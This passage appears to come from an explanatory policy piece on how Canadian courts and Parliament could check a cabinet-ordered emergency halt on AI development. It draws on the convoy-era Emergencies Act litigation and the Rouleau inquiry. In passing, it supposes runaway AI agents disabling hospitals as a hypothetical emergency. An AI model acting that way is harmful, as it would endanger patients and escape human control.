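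Parliament has changed some related laws. The government's response mentioned possible changes to sabotage law, and that June Parliament created a new offence for essential infrastructure. A future cabinet could adopt several of Rouleau's ideas, such as keeping a full written record, without legislation.

### What a court can correct after a halt has ended

The courts were the slowest check. The Federal Court ruled almost two years after the Proclamation and the Federal Court of Appeal almost four years after, and the Supreme Court has yet to hear the case. On the same timetable, a one-year AI halt would have ended about 11 months before the first judgment.

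Judges would probably move faster if the halt were still in force. The convoy case lost much of its urgency when the government revoked the declaration, and the parties then spent time arguing over cabinet's records. Rouleau proposed sending challenges to a public order declaration straight to the Federal Court of Appeal, which would remove one stage. The government answered that people could already challenge a declaration in court, which does not address the delay. Because the proposal covers only public order declarations, it would not help anyone challenging a public welfare emergency declared over runaway agents.

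A developer could ask a judge to suspend the order while the case continued. The judge would consider whether the developer had a serious legal argument, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and which side would suffer more. The request would almost certainly fail if the developer's AI agents were disabling hospitals. It would have a better chance if cabinet had stopped a training run because of a disputed prediction, although judges usually assume that a government order serves the public interest.

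After the halt ended, a court could still declare it unlawful and overturn a conviction for disobeying it. The court could also award damages in some cases, including for a breach of the Charter. Even a late ruling would clarify what the next cabinet may legally do.

A court could not give the developer back its lost time. If a foreign competitor released a similar model during the halt, damages might cover some of the lost sales, but the developer would no longer be first. Privacy is also hard to restore. In the convoy cases, courts ruled against the banks' disclosures long after police had received the information.
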